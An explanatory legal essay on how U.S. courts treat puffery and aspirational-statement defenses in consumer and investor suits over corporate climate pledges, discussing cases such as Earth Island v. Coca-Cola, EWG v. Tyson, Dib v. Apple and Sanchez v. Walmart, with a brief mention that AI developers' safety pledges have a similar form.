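# Puffery and aspirational-statement defenses in lawsuits over corporate climate pledges, and what they imply for AI safety commitments

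## Climate pledges and the laws used to challenge them

A company accused of misleading the public may raise a puffery or aspirational-statement defense, arguing that its words could not have misled anyone. *Puffery* is promotional talk so vague or exaggerated that the law assumes no reasonable person relies on it, such as a café's claim to pour the best coffee in town. An *aspirational statement* expresses a goal, hope or value rather than an existing fact. A court that accepts either defense will usually hold that the statement is not *actionable*, meaning that it cannot support a legal claim, regardless of what the company was doing when it made the statement.

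Companies sued over net-zero targets often raise puffery and aspirational-statement defenses, with mixed results. AI developers now publish promises about how they will assess and limit severe risks, and like climate pledges, these mix firm commitments with hopes. Courts have had more time to consider climate pledges, so the rules are easier to see in those cases.

### What a company promises when it sets a net-zero target

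A *net-zero target* is a company's stated aim to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a given date and balance the rest with removals or offsets. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit et al., 2025) counted 1,245 such targets among 1,987 of the world's largest listed companies, up from 417 in December 2020.

The phrase "net zero by 2050" leaves several things unspecified, including whose emissions count. Companies sort emissions into three scopes. *Scope 1* covers a company's direct emissions, *Scope 2* those of the energy it buys, and *Scope 3* those of its suppliers and customers. For an oil producer, the petrol that drivers burn falls under Scope 3, so a target limited to Scopes 1 and 2 can omit most of the emissions its business causes. According to the GHG Protocol, the accounting standard that defines the scopes, Scope 3 can be a company's largest source of emissions. Straub and colleagues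 found that many companies still leave it out of their targets.

A company can also count *offsets*, which are credits for emissions avoided or removed elsewhere, against its own emissions. Each credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide. A recurring doubt is whether the project behind the credit would have gone ahead without the buyer's money. Paying to protect a forest, for example, saves no carbon if nobody was going to cut it down. Almost a third of the companies in the Stocktake's database allow credits to count toward their targets, and 60% of those set no conditions, such as a cap on how many they may use. Without such conditions, a company could reach net zero on paper while its own emissions barely changed.

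Nobody can show in 2026 that a company has missed a 2050 target. Outsiders can check an interim target, such as one for 2030, sooner, but companies can drop it before it comes due. In the first half of 2025, the thirty largest food and agriculture companies dropped ten climate targets due before 2030 and added none. Across all sectors, 31% of the 1,245 companies with net-zero targets had published no plan for reaching them. Only 90 met every item on a checklist that included an interim target, a plan, annual progress reports, clear terms for using carbon credits and coverage of all three emissions scopes.

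Voluntary standards close some of these gaps. The best known comes from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate climate targets and does not let companies use offsets to meet them. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published*, describes the standard as a general benchmark for a "credible" pledge. According to Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, the June 2026 revision made the long-term net-zero target optional and shifted the emphasis to five-year targets. They worry that companies can now choose among so many methods that SBTi approval may no longer distinguish demanding targets from those that barely qualify.

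Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, explains that under the revised standard companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", that is, by using every available means to cut emissions. This wording could help defendants, because a company that promises its best efforts has not promised a result. A plaintiff who claims that such a promise was false probably has to show that the company did not make the effort, not only that it missed the target.

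### Who sues, and under which law

Most of the American suits rest on state consumer protection statutes. Many states modeled these on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses to police deceptive business practices. Private parties cannot sue under the federal act, so they sue under the state versions. These laws vary in wording and scope. Massachusetts prohibits deceptive acts in any trade or commerce. New York City's law covers only statements made in connection with a sale, and an appeals court called it narrower than the consumer laws of other places, according to a summary of the ruling in the Climate Litigation Database.

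*Carbon Reduction Commitments and Greenwashing Liability in the United States* (Husselbee, 2026), a paper from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law program, lists eleven consumer-protection cases over climate and sustainability claims. Consumers brought seven, nonprofits two, a city one, and a state attorney general one. Courts dismissed five of the seven consumer suits entirely. Three of the four suits by nonprofits and governments got past the initial stage.

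With only eleven cases, there is no way to tell whether the type of plaintiff or the type of statement explains that difference. The five failed consumer suits all challenged claims about a product as it is now, such as a "carbon neutral" label, while the governments and nonprofits all challenged statements about whole companies.

Investors instead use federal securities law, chiefly Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraud in securities trading. They must show much more, and in detail from the start of the case. An investor must identify an important misstatement that the company made knowingly or recklessly in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, and show that investors relied on it and lost money as a result. Congress has also created a *safe harbor* that protects companies from private suits over certain forward-looking statements.

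The same pledge can expose a company to both kinds of case. Husselbee points out that a company may hedge its target carefully in its investor filings, and consumers may then cite those hedges as proof that its advertising sounded too certain. Conversely, investors may cite a firm promise in an advertisement when internal documents contain no credible way to keep it.

### The reasonable consumer, the reasonable investor and materiality

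Judges in both kinds of case assess a statement by its likely effect on a hypothetical person. Consumer law uses the *reasonable consumer*, an ordinary buyer whose likely understanding determines whether a statement misleads. The FTC considers an advertisement's net impression and, if the seller targets a particular group, how reasonable members of that group would understand it.

In one suit, buyers of Evian water argued that "carbon neutral" on the label had to be misleading, because nobody can produce, bottle and ship water without emissions. A federal court in New York dismissed their claims. Their reading was possible, but the court thought a reasonable consumer who read the full label would not take "carbon neutral" as a promise of zero emissions.

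The *reasonable investor* is the counterpart in securities law. *Materiality* is whether a fact would matter to a reasonable investor or consumer making a decision. The Supreme Court set the standard test for investors in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), holding that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the total mix of available information. In consumer law, the FTC similarly treats a misleading statement as deceptive only if it is material to consumers' decisions.

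Husselbee considers the investor's test substantially more demanding and says it typically screens out vague, aspirational language. The two tests could produce different results on the same facts. The quality of an airline's offsets might sway a traveler choosing between two similar flights, but it may matter little to a shareholder looking at fuel costs, debt and ticket sales.

### Why most rulings come before any evidence

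An American civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts. The company being sued usually responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case before either side gathers evidence. The judge deciding the motion takes the alleged facts as true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim. If they would, the case moves into discovery, where the parties hand over documents and answer questions under oath. After that, either side can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. A trial comes last, and many cases settle before then.

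Puffery arguments suit a motion to dismiss because the company needs no evidence. It only asks the judge to read the pledge and conclude that no reasonable person would rely on it. If the motion succeeds, the case ends before the plaintiff can obtain the company's internal emails about the target.

The cases that survive move slowly. Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019, a judge let the suit go ahead in 2021, and the case was still in pretrial litigation in mid-2026. The District of Columbia sued Exxon, Shell, BP and Chevron in 2020. The court has allowed that case to continue (Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance, *DC Court Allows DC Attorney General's Greenwashing Lawsuit Against Fossil Fuel Companies*), but the next hearing, in January 2027, is a conference about discovery. A third suit, by the nonprofit Environmental Working Group against the meat company Tyson Foods, survived a motion to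 dismiss in February 2025 and settled that November, so no court decided whether Tyson's net-zero pledge was misleading.

A ruling that a suit may proceed therefore means that the defendant broke the law if the plaintiff's allegations are true, which the court has not yet decided. A dismissal does not always end a case, because judges sometimes let the plaintiff rewrite the complaint, and plaintiffs can appeal. The consumers who lost a suit over Apple's "carbon-neutral" watch in February 2026, for example, have appealed.

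### Standing

A plaintiff first needs *standing*, the right to bring the case. In federal court, that requires a concrete injury that is traceable to the company's conduct and that a favorable ruling would likely remedy. A shopper who bought something with a green label has not obviously suffered an injury, so consumers usually argue that they paid a *price premium*, an extra amount they would not have paid had they known the truth. They have to support that claim. In *Blackburn v. Etsy*, a federal court in California dismissed a complaint against the online marketplace because the buyers had not shown that they could have found the products elsewhere, let alone for less.

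States can sue more easily than individual buyers can, because they don't need to identify a customer who made a purchase. A state can sue on behalf of its residents if the alleged harm affects a substantial part of the population and the state's interest is distinct from that of individual buyers.

The District of Columbia's consumer statute goes further, letting public interest organizations sue on behalf of consumers without having bought anything or lost any money themselves. This rule is very likely why both of the nonprofit suits on Husselbee's list went through the District's courts. It has also given those courts unusual influence over corporate targets, because nonprofits can challenge a company's promises as a whole without tying the case to a particular purchase.

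### The Green Guides

Courts often look to the FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides, to decide what an environmental claim means. The guides set out the agency's views on how consumers are likely to understand such claims. They are not binding, and if the FTC sues a company, it must still prove deception under the federal act. At least twelve states, however, have made them a binding standard, by Husselbee's count, and at least 27 states and territories treat them as persuasive.

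The FTC's Guides offer little guidance on net zero. They have no section on the term, and most corporate net-zero pledges came after the Guides. The closest thing is a short section on offsets. It says sellers should measure reductions by reliable methods and not sell the same reduction twice. They should clearly disclose if the reductions will not happen for two years or more. They should also not sell a reduction that the law already required, such as methane that a landfill has to capture anyway. None of this helps a judge decide whether a food company may say "net zero by 2050" without a plan.

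The FTC asked the public about "net zero" and "carbon neutral" claims in its first review of the Green Guides since 2012, according to Holland & Knight's *FTC Proposes to Clarify Green Guides for Climate Claims* (2023). It had not revised the Guides by July 2026, so judges have had to assess these claims without updated guidance. In the Evian case, the court assumed, without deciding, that "carbon neutral" is not one of the broad environmental claims that the Guides warn against.

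That warning seems to conflict with the puffery defense, which protects sellers whose claims are vague. The FTC advises sellers against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly" because people can take them in many ways and no seller could prove every meaning true. The two may be compatible because the Guides cover claims about a product, package or service, and a company's statements about itself might be treated differently. But a net-zero target is usually a promise about the whole company, and companies also use it to help sell their products, so it is not clear which kind of claim it is.

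### The defense in its plainest form

The FTC has filed a brief supporting the four oil companies in the District of Columbia's case against them. Newsroom America's *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception Case* (2026) reported the filing on December 3, 2026. In the *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* (an amicus is an outsider who offers a court its views), the agency calls the companies' sustainability and brand advertising "classic" puffery and argues that the statements were not material to consumers. The brief may matter more in this case than it would elsewhere because the District's consumer statute requires courts to give weight to the FTC's interpretations.

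Lawyers tend to group three distinct arguments under the name "puffery", and a company can win on one while losing on another.

In the strict sense, puffery is the defense that a company's words were too vague to be false. It works well for a slogan about caring for the planet, which no evidence could prove or disprove. It works less well for a target that specifies a percentage, a date and the emissions scopes it covers, so a company that follows good practice in setting targets gives up some of this protection.

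**Companies argue that their pledges concern the future.** A target for 2050 is not yet true or false, however precise it is. Plaintiffs usually reply that a promise also implies that the company now intends to act on it. The District of Columbia's highest court accepted a version of that reply in a case about Coca-Cola's recycling goals.

A company can argue that nobody relied on its climate pledges, but how much this helps depends on the law it is sued under. Under Rule 10b-5, investors must plead reliance. Under the FTC's test for deception, it is enough that a statement would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and would matter to their decision, even if no one can name a buyer who was deceived. Under that test, the defense becomes an argument about materiality. The FTC makes this argument in support of the oil companies, saying the District is only speculating that better-informed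 drivers might have behaved differently.

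## Puffery: when a claim is too vague to be false

The strict puffery defense, that the words were too vague to be false, grew out of older disputes over quack medicine and vacuum cleaners. In the early 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a device for warding off influenza and offered £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still fell ill. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and asked for the money. The company replied that its offer was a mere puff. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the English Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was sincere. *Carlill* was a contract case, but judges in advertising cases still reason in much the same way, and are less likely to dismiss a seller's words as sales talk when they include concrete details.

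*Vulcan Metals v. Simmons* (1918) is the classic American case. The buyer of a vacuum-cleaner business complained that the seller had overpraised the machines. Judge Learned Hand thought no sensible person takes such praise seriously, and likened it to what campaign managers claim before an election. But the seller had also told the buyer that nobody had yet put the machines on the market. That claim was either true or false, and Hand thought the buyer could sue over it.

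Hand's reasoning depended on this buyer being able to examine the machine and judge it about as well as the seller could. Where a buyer reasonably relies on the seller's superior knowledge, Hand thought, even a false opinion might be actionable. The leading modern tests focus mainly on the wording of a claim and give little weight to what each side knows. This helps companies that make climate claims, because a shopper can't inspect a company's emissions the way a manufacturer can inspect a vacuum cleaner.

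### Vague boasts and obvious exaggerations

Much of the modern law comes from cases under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets companies sue competitors for false advertising. Judges in consumer suits borrow from these cases. They often cite *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (5th Cir. 2000), a federal appeals court ruling that separates two kinds of puffery. A vague boast, such as "Better Pizza", is a claim of superiority so general that a buyer can only take it as opinion. An obvious exaggeration is so inflated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it.

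The law excuses vague boasts because nobody can prove them false, and obvious exaggerations, even plainly false ones, because nobody believes them. In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), the D.C. Court of Appeals used "Red Bull gives you wings" as an example of exaggeration. The slogan still led to a $13 million settlement, and the court thought it might be actionable if buyers took it to mean that the drink did much more than a cup of coffee. Companies sued over climate pledges tend to rely on vagueness, since few would want to argue that their pledge was too far-fetched for anyone to believe.

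Papa John's had used the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." since 1995. The Fifth Circuit held that the slogan on its own was puffery, because "better" can't be measured when it describes food. The company later attached the slogan to advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with its competitors'. Papa John's used fresh-packed tomatoes and filtered water, while Pizza Hut used tomato paste and tap water. The comparisons were true, but the trial evidence showed no measurable difference in the finished sauce or dough. The court concluded that the comparisons gave "better" a definition and made the slogan misleading in those advertisements.

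Papa John's still won. Because the advertisements were misleading rather than literally false, Pizza Hut had to show that they mattered to buyers' decisions, and the court found that it had not. Papa John's avoided an injunction against the slogan and about $468,000 in damages.

Context could change the meaning of a climate slogan in the same way. "Moving toward a cleaner future" means little by itself. But if an oil company printed it under a photograph of its wind farm, next to a figure for its spending on wind power, a reader might take it to mean that wind is a substantial part of the business.

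### Whether a vague word can be false

Courts disagree most about vague words that still carry some meaning. The Tenth Circuit took the strict position in *Bimbo Bakeries v. Sycamore* (2022). U.S. Bakery sold bread in several western states under the tagline "Fresh. Local. Quality." A competitor, Bimbo Bakeries, argued that "local" meant baked in the state of sale, which much of the bread was not. A jury agreed, found the false advertising willful and awarded $8,027,720 in damages. The trial judge cut the award to $83,398 because Bimbo's consumer survey covered only Utah, and people elsewhere might understand "local" differently. The Tenth Circuit then reversed the verdict.

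Only a statement of fact can be false under the Lanham Act, and the court defined this as a claim that people can judge true or false by checking evidence. It thought "local" failed this test for two reasons. The word could refer to where a company bakes its bread, the workers it hires, the materials it buys or the causes it supports. Even if it refers to baking, nobody agrees on how many miles away a loaf stops being local. The court said a competitor could have sued over U.S. Bakery's earlier tagline, "Freshly Baked in Utah", if it was untrue. It also accepted that some shoppers might have understood "local" as Bimbo did and bought the bread for that reason, but it said that misunderstanding an opinion doesn't turn it into a statement of fact.

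The D.C. Court of Appeals rejected this analysis in the Coca-Cola case. It observed that a Washingtonian who says they support the "local" football team might mean Washington's or perhaps Baltimore's, but would have deceived the listener if they meant the Los Angeles Rams.

The D.C. court seems right about distance. Someone who isn't sure whether a bakery 150 miles away is local can still be sure that one 2,000 miles away is not. But the football example doesn't address the Tenth Circuit's other point, that "local" may not refer to distance. A company that bakes in Idaho could be called local in Utah because it employs hundreds of people there.

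The same distinction matters for climate claims. "Low-carbon" has no exact threshold, but it refers to emissions, and a coal plant is clearly not low-carbon. "Responsible" could refer to emissions, wages, safety or taxes, so it is much harder to say what conduct would make it false. A court that follows the D.C. approach could easily let a suit over "low-carbon" proceed but dismiss one over "responsible".

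Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. The Lanham Act requires a false or misleading statement of fact. The District's consumer law also covers ambiguity and innuendo that tend to mislead, so a company can break it without saying anything false.

### Judge or jury

Juries found against the advertiser in both *Pizza Hut* and *Bimbo Bakeries*, and appeals courts overturned both verdicts. If vagueness is a question of law, a judge can decide it by reading the complaint, but if it depends on how people understand the words, a jury normally decides it, and the plaintiff gets to gather evidence first.

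An early ruling on puffery often decides the case, because a company that loses it has good reason to settle rather than face the cost and embarrassment of discovery.

It also determines whether a consumer survey carries any weight as evidence. The Tenth Circuit held that a survey cannot turn an opinion into a fact. Some people in Bimbo's survey thought "local" meant baked inside the store, and by that definition a bakery one block away would be advertising falsely if it called its bread local. The D.C. Court of Appeals, however, regards surveys as one reasonable way to learn what buyers understand.

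Most courts treat the effect of such statements on buyers as a question of fact for the jury, except in clear cases. The D.C. court cited rulings to this effect from Pennsylvania's highest court and from the Second and Ninth Circuits. But judges often find the answer clear. The Northern District of California's *Dib v. Apple Inc* (2026) quotes an earlier decision that described an "ever-increasing number of cases" in which courts had properly dismissed suits over allegedly misleading labels.

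According to Crowell & Moring's *A Circuit by Circuit Review of the False Ad Puffery Defense* (2022), identical wording can be puffery in one circuit and false advertising in another. The law firm's example is a series of suits over Champion dog food, which the maker advertised as "biologically appropriate" and made with "fresh and regional ingredients". The Tenth Circuit held that both phrases were puffery. A company that makes the same climate claim nationwide may therefore have a stronger puffery defense in some courts than in others.

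### Three claims on a box of fish sticks

In *Sanchez v. Walmart, Inc.*, decided in May 2024, Judge Manish Shah of the Northern District of Illinois had to distinguish puffery from factual claims about sustainability. Marissa Sanchez had bought frozen fish sticks and two other Walmart seafood products. She alleged that the suppliers used methods, such as trawling with large nets, that harm marine life and deplete fish stocks. The fish sticks carried three sustainability claims, and Shah treated each differently.

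The front of the box had the blue mark of the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries. Shah dismissed the challenge to this mark because it indicated only that the product met the Council's standards, which was true even if the standards were too lax.

On the back, Walmart said it was committed to seafood sustainability and gave a link to its website, where it described itself as "on a path to becoming a regenerative company". Judge Shah held that this was puffery and called it "corporate blather about Walmart's aspirations". He added that it was perhaps also "Orwellian doublespeak", but not actionable.

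The claim over the third item, a round stamp on the front that read "Sustainably Sourced – 100% – Sustainability", could proceed. Walmart argued that "sustainable" only means that the supply will continue. Shah consulted three dictionaries and concluded that Walmart's meaning and the buyer's overlap, because fishing that does enough damage to a species eventually ends the supply. A reasonable consumer could expect "sustainable" seafood to come from fisheries that avoid long-term depletion. Unlike the Tenth Circuit, which had treated the many meanings of "local" as a reason to end its analysis, Shah looked for what the meanings of "sustainable" had in common and asked whether the alleged facts conflicted with that shared meaning.

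Both the stamp and the text on the back used the word "sustainability", but the stamp described the fish in the box, while the text on the back described Walmart's attitude to fish in general. Shah cited other rulings that fit this pattern. A California court had found puffery where Starbucks said that a product "supports sustainably sourced cocoa", and an Illinois court had let a suit go ahead over a "sustainable" label at the supermarket chain ALDI. If courts draw the line here, a company may be able to turn a claim into puffery just by putting "we are committed to" in front of it.

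Sanchez agreed to end the suit that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Walmart Ends Consumer Suit Over Fish Sustainability Marketing* (2024). No court decided whether the stamp had misled anyone.

### "Carbon neutral" as a statement about the present

A company that calls a product "carbon neutral" is making a claim about the present. When sued, it usually argues that the claim is true or that the plaintiff has no good reason to call it false, and seldom that the phrase means nothing. Of the five main cases, Husselbee lists only those against Apple and Delta as ongoing in August 2026.

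Apple advertised some of its watches as carbon neutral. It accepted the buyers' definition of the term, that making and using the watch adds no net carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, so the dispute was over the offsets. The buyers argued that four forestry and land projects in Kenya, China and Paraguay had removed less carbon than their credits represented. They relied on an analysis of satellite data but named no scientist or expert behind it. Their lawyer told the judge that "a handful of law firms" had done the work.

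The buyers also argued that Apple had not used enough credits. It had retired 70,300 of them, taking them off the market so that nobody else could count them. At one tonne per credit and an estimated 8.1 kilograms of emissions per watch, that would cover about 8.7 million watches. The buyers estimated that Apple had sold 10.2 million carbon-neutral watches in 2024. They took a figure of 34 million for all Apple Watches from two websites and assumed, without explanation, that 30% were the carbon-neutral models.

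The Northern District of California dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the buyers had not plausibly alleged that Apple's claims were false. The court did not find that the claims were puffery, or that they were true. The judge allowed the buyers to amend their complaint, but they declined and asked for a final judgment, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Dib v. Apple Inc*. Their appeal is before the Ninth Circuit.

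The Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental nonprofit, took Apple's side. Trellis' *Apple prevails in US greenwashing suit over 'carbon neutral' claims* (2026) reported that the group feared companies would conclude from a loss that they could not rely on outside verification of their offsets. Apple had already lost a similar case in Germany in August 2025, on a more specific point. Its offsets were guaranteed only until 2029, but consumers could reasonably expect the projects to continue until at least 2050.

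The suit against Delta has gone further. Mayanna Berrin challenged the company's claim to be the first carbon-neutral airline, alleging among other things that its offsets paid for projects that would probably have happened anyway and stored carbon only temporarily. In March 2024 a federal court in California found one of her state consumer claims adequate, as the Climate Litigation Database's *Berrin v. Delta Air Lines Inc* records. It dismissed two others as "inadequately pleaded", according to Bloomberg Law's *Delta Air Lines Gets Carbon-Neutral Marketing Lawsuit Narrowed* (2024). In December 2024 Delta tried again to narrow the case and lost. Berrin has since sought to represent other customers, which Delta opposes in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Class Certification*. As of August 2026 the court had not decided whether Delta's claim was false.

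The judge in the Apple case thought the two suits differed mainly in their evidence. Berrin had alleged that scientists and government regulators found Delta's carbon reductions grossly misstated, while the Apple buyers had no comparable authorities supporting their numbers.

Airlines also have a defense under a federal statute that prevents states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. The California court held that the statute did not block Berrin's suit, but in January 2024 a federal court in Virginia relied on it to dismiss a suit over KLM's climate marketing.

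In *Dwyer v. Allbirds* (2022), the plaintiff objected to a shoe company's "Low Carbon Footprint" claim because the calculation left out some sources of emissions. Allbirds had published which emissions it counted, and the plaintiff did not allege that it had miscalculated them. A federal court in New York dismissed the suit permanently because the plaintiff had criticized the method but had not described a misleading statement.

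*Salguero v. Mondelēz* (2025) concerned snack bars labeled "climate neutral certified". An Illinois federal court dismissed the suit because the bars did have that certification. The court suggested that "climate neutral" without "certified" might have received closer scrutiny.

The outcome of the Evian case, *Dorris v. Danone*, is less clear because the New York court seems to have changed its mind. The Northern District of Illinois cited the New York court's January 2024 ruling as one against Danone, because "carbon neutral" could mislead even beside a certifier's mark. The New York court partly reconsidered that ruling in November 2024 and most likely dismissed the claims then.

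Companies can avoid liability with a claim that is too vague to test, as Walmart's commitment was, or with one that is narrow and accurate, as Mondelēz's label was. A broad claim in plain words, such as "100%" sustainable or "carbon-neutral airline", has neither protection.

### Whether people rely on puffery

Judges applying the puffery rule assume that people discount vague praise, and they seldom check whether this is true. The law professor David Hoffman argued in *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (2006) that when courts say buyers ignore it, they are often really deciding which kinds of selling and buying to encourage.

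Court cases offer mixed evidence on whether vague claims influence consumers. Papa John's had invested more than $300 million in its slogan, which suggests that some customers relied on it. The D.C. Court of Appeals likewise reasoned that companies' efforts to look environmentally friendly suggest that even vague assurances affect consumers, though it acknowledged that people might dismiss them as jargon.

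But a slogan can work because people remember it, whether or not they believe it. Similarly, a survey may show how people understand a word without showing that it changed what they bought. At a trial that lasted more than three weeks, Pizza Hut's expert testified that consumers say they prefer fresh dough to frozen. The Fifth Circuit still found no proof that the advertisements had mattered to anyone choosing a pizza.

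The rule has a practical argument in its favor even if some people do rely on puffery. The Tenth Circuit warned that if surveys could set the meaning of a slogan, advertisers could not predict what they might have to prove and might drop useful claims. The rule also lets a judge end a weak suit before either side pays for discovery.

That saving depends on judges applying the rule early, but in *Pizza Hut* and *Bimbo Bakeries* the parties had already paid for full trials. When a judge applies it early, nobody has yet gathered evidence about how buyers understood the words. The Apple ruling suggests another way to end weak suits cheaply. The judge did not have to decide whether "carbon neutral" was vague, because the buyers had no credible support for calling it false. This approach screens out suits for poor evidence rather than for vague language, which seems closer to what a filter should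 do. But it is hard on plaintiffs, who need outside evidence against a company before they can see any of the company's own evidence.

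## A target as a statement of what the company now intends

A company can argue that a target too precise to be puffery was still only a goal. The usual reply is that a promise implies a present intention to act on it, an argument much older than climate pledges. Lawyers call the implied claim a *statement of present intention*, and it is false if the speaker has no such intention.

### Horses, vans and a supply of fish

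The classic source for this idea is the English Court of Appeal's *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors issued a circular asking the public for loans, which they said they would use to finish altering the company's buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop its supply of fish. They actually wanted the money to pay the company's debts. A man who lent money and lost it sued them for deceit. The directors replied that they had only stated an intention, and that failing to carry out an intention does not make anyone liable.

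The court ruled for the lender. Lord Justice Bowen said that someone's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", so a person who misstates it has misstated a fact.

Lord Justice Cotton accepted that the directors must have expected the company to do well, because they had lent it their own money. But they had misstated the purpose of the loan they sought from investors, and their confidence in the business did not make that statement true. By the same logic, a company that sincerely hopes to reach net zero could still mislead people by announcing that target if it does not intend to do anything to meet it.

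Bowen would not have held the directors liable if they had merely suggested possible uses for part of the money, so a company that says it is "exploring ways" to cut emissions implies much less than one that says it will cut them by half. The lender also had to prove dishonesty. Bowen thought the circular gave a false impression of how the company would repay its mortgage, but he set this aside because the lender had not shown that the directors had done so fraudulently.

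### Coca-Cola's recycling goals

The D.C. Court of Appeals applied this idea to corporate environmental goals in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company*. Earth Island, an environmental nonprofit, sued in June 2021, alleging that Coca-Cola presented itself as environmentally sustainable while generating 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year, more than any other company. The case was about plastic, but several of the goals had the same form as a net-zero target.

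Coca-Cola said it would make all of its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use at least 50% recycled material in it by 2030. By 2030, it also planned to help collect and recycle a bottle or can for every one it sold. Its other statements were much vaguer, a typical one being "We act in ways to create a more sustainable and better shared future." Nearly all of them appeared on the company's website, in its 2019 sustainability report or on its Twitter feed.

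According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola Co*, the trial court dismissed the suit in November 2022, finding that the statements were aspirational, that they described the company's ethos rather than its products, and that Earth Island could not combine a "mosaic" of separate statements into one general misrepresentation.

The first ground is hard to reconcile with the percentages and dates. The trial judge regarded even these as "future, aspirational goals", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Brands Association's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2023), which supported Coca-Cola on appeal. On that view, a company could make its target as precise as it liked and still be safe from this kind of suit.

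### The reversal

The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal in August 2024. It found that Earth Island had plausibly described three ways Coca-Cola might mislead consumers.

One concerned the company's overall image. Coca-Cola presented itself as working toward sustainability while allegedly intending to keep producing single-use plastic on a massive scale. The court compared this to marketing light cigarettes as healthier. Light cigarettes may contain less tar, but calling them healthier could easily make a smoker forget that they are still among the worst things a person can consume.

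Earth Island also alleged that only 8.7% of recyclable plastic in the United States is recycled, so consumers who read about Coca-Cola's recycling efforts might greatly overestimate what those efforts could achieve. This allegation describes a *half-truth*, a literally true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. It does not depend on what Coca-Cola intends, because the company could be fully committed to recycling and still mislead people about how well recycling works.

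Only the claim about the dated targets rested directly on *Edgington*, and the court quoted Bowen's line about digestion to support it. A reasonable consumer would think that Coca-Cola was taking the steps needed to reach its targets, but Earth Island alleged that the company was not taking them and did not intend to.

To illustrate, the court imagined an obese husband who assures his wife that he will do what it takes to lose a lot of weight this year. He hopes the weight will come off by itself and never means to change how he eats or exercises. Halfway through the year, having done nothing, he tells her that he is doing what it takes. The court thought his first assurance misrepresented his intentions and the second was a lie. Eating a salad once instead of his usual cheeseburger would make little difference.

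The court stressed that the husband did not mislead his wife by failing to lose weight. Likewise, a company does not misrepresent anything merely by missing its target. The plaintiff has to show that the company never intended to take steps that could achieve it.

This is different from showing that the company meant to deceive anyone. The directors in *Edgington* were liable only because they had been dishonest or reckless. Under the parts of the District's consumer statute that Earth Island relied on, a company can be liable for an innocent misstatement even if no consumer believed it. So Coca-Cola's marketing department could have misled people if the company was not pursuing its targets, even if the department thought it was.

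The court also rejected the trial judge's other two grounds. It held that statements about packaging are statements about products, because the packaging is part of what Coca-Cola sells, and that several statements can mislead in combination even if none would alone. A consumer may reasonably connect green advertisements seen on different days.

A plaintiff still cannot take statements out of context or assemble a collection that no consumer would see together. But the statements on Coca-Cola's website were enough by themselves for the suit to proceed, and the appeals court thought a curious consumer could find the rest with some casual Googling. The trial judge had worried about having to examine the company's conduct worldwide over several decades. The appeals court thought this concern was overstated, because Earth Island wanted no damages for past statements and had challenged only those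 that Coca-Cola was still making.

The court expressly declined to say whether Earth Island's claims were true. Evidence would still have to show what consumers think a company means by "more sustainable" and whether Coca-Cola's efforts matched its words.

No court appears to have answered them since. Earth Island Institute's *Coca-Cola Must Face Greenwashing Lawsuit in D.C* (2024) announced that the case was going back to the trial court for a decision on the merits, but the Climate Litigation Database had no later entry as of May 2026. The deadline for fully recyclable packaging has since passed. Even if Coca-Cola missed it, Earth Island would still have to prove that the company had not been trying to meet it.

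Coca-Cola won a separate case that Earth Island brought in California, according to Patterson Belknap's *Firm Secures Summary Judgment in Public Nuisance Suit on Behalf of Coca-Cola* (2026), an announcement by the company's lawyers. Earth Island alleged in that case that promoting plastic containers as recyclable was a public nuisance. The court did not decide whether Coca-Cola intended to meet its targets.

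### Tyson's net-zero target

Five months after the Coca-Cola ruling, a D.C. trial judge applied it to a net-zero target. The Environmental Working Group (EWG) had sued Tyson Foods over the company's aim to reach net zero by 2050 and its advertising of "climate-smart" beef. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (February 2025), Judge Julie Becker let both claims proceed.

EWG alleged that Tyson's target was impossible as well as unrealistic. More than half of the company's emissions were methane from cattle digestion and manure, and EWG said Tyson had no plan to reduce them significantly. EWG also alleged that Tyson's calculations left out land-use change, a major source of emissions. It argued that nobody can credibly plan to cancel out emissions without knowing how large they are.

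The complaint also alleges that offsets would not close the gap. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Working Group v. Tyson Foods, Inc* gives EWG's estimate that, even if Tyson cut its emissions by 75%, offsetting the rest would take 30 to 48 million acres of preserved American forest (Georgia covers about 38 million acres).

Tyson answered that it was gathering emissions data, had launched pilot projects and had invested $42 million in climate-smart practices. It said it also expected to put $2.9 billion into sustainability research and development by 2050. Becker replied that this was "not the point". EWG had alleged a "fundamental mismatch" between what Tyson was doing and what the target required, and consumers had no way of knowing how large that mismatch was. EWG had not claimed that Tyson was doing nothing.

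Becker did not assess the figures. Spread over 25 years, $2.9 billion is about $116 million a year. The New Lede's *Tyson agrees to settlement over climate-smart beef claims* (2025) reported annual sales of $54.4 billion, so the spending would be roughly 0.2% of sales. That ratio does not show whether the spending was adequate, which depends on what it would cost to eliminate the emissions. Nobody had yet had to prove that cost.

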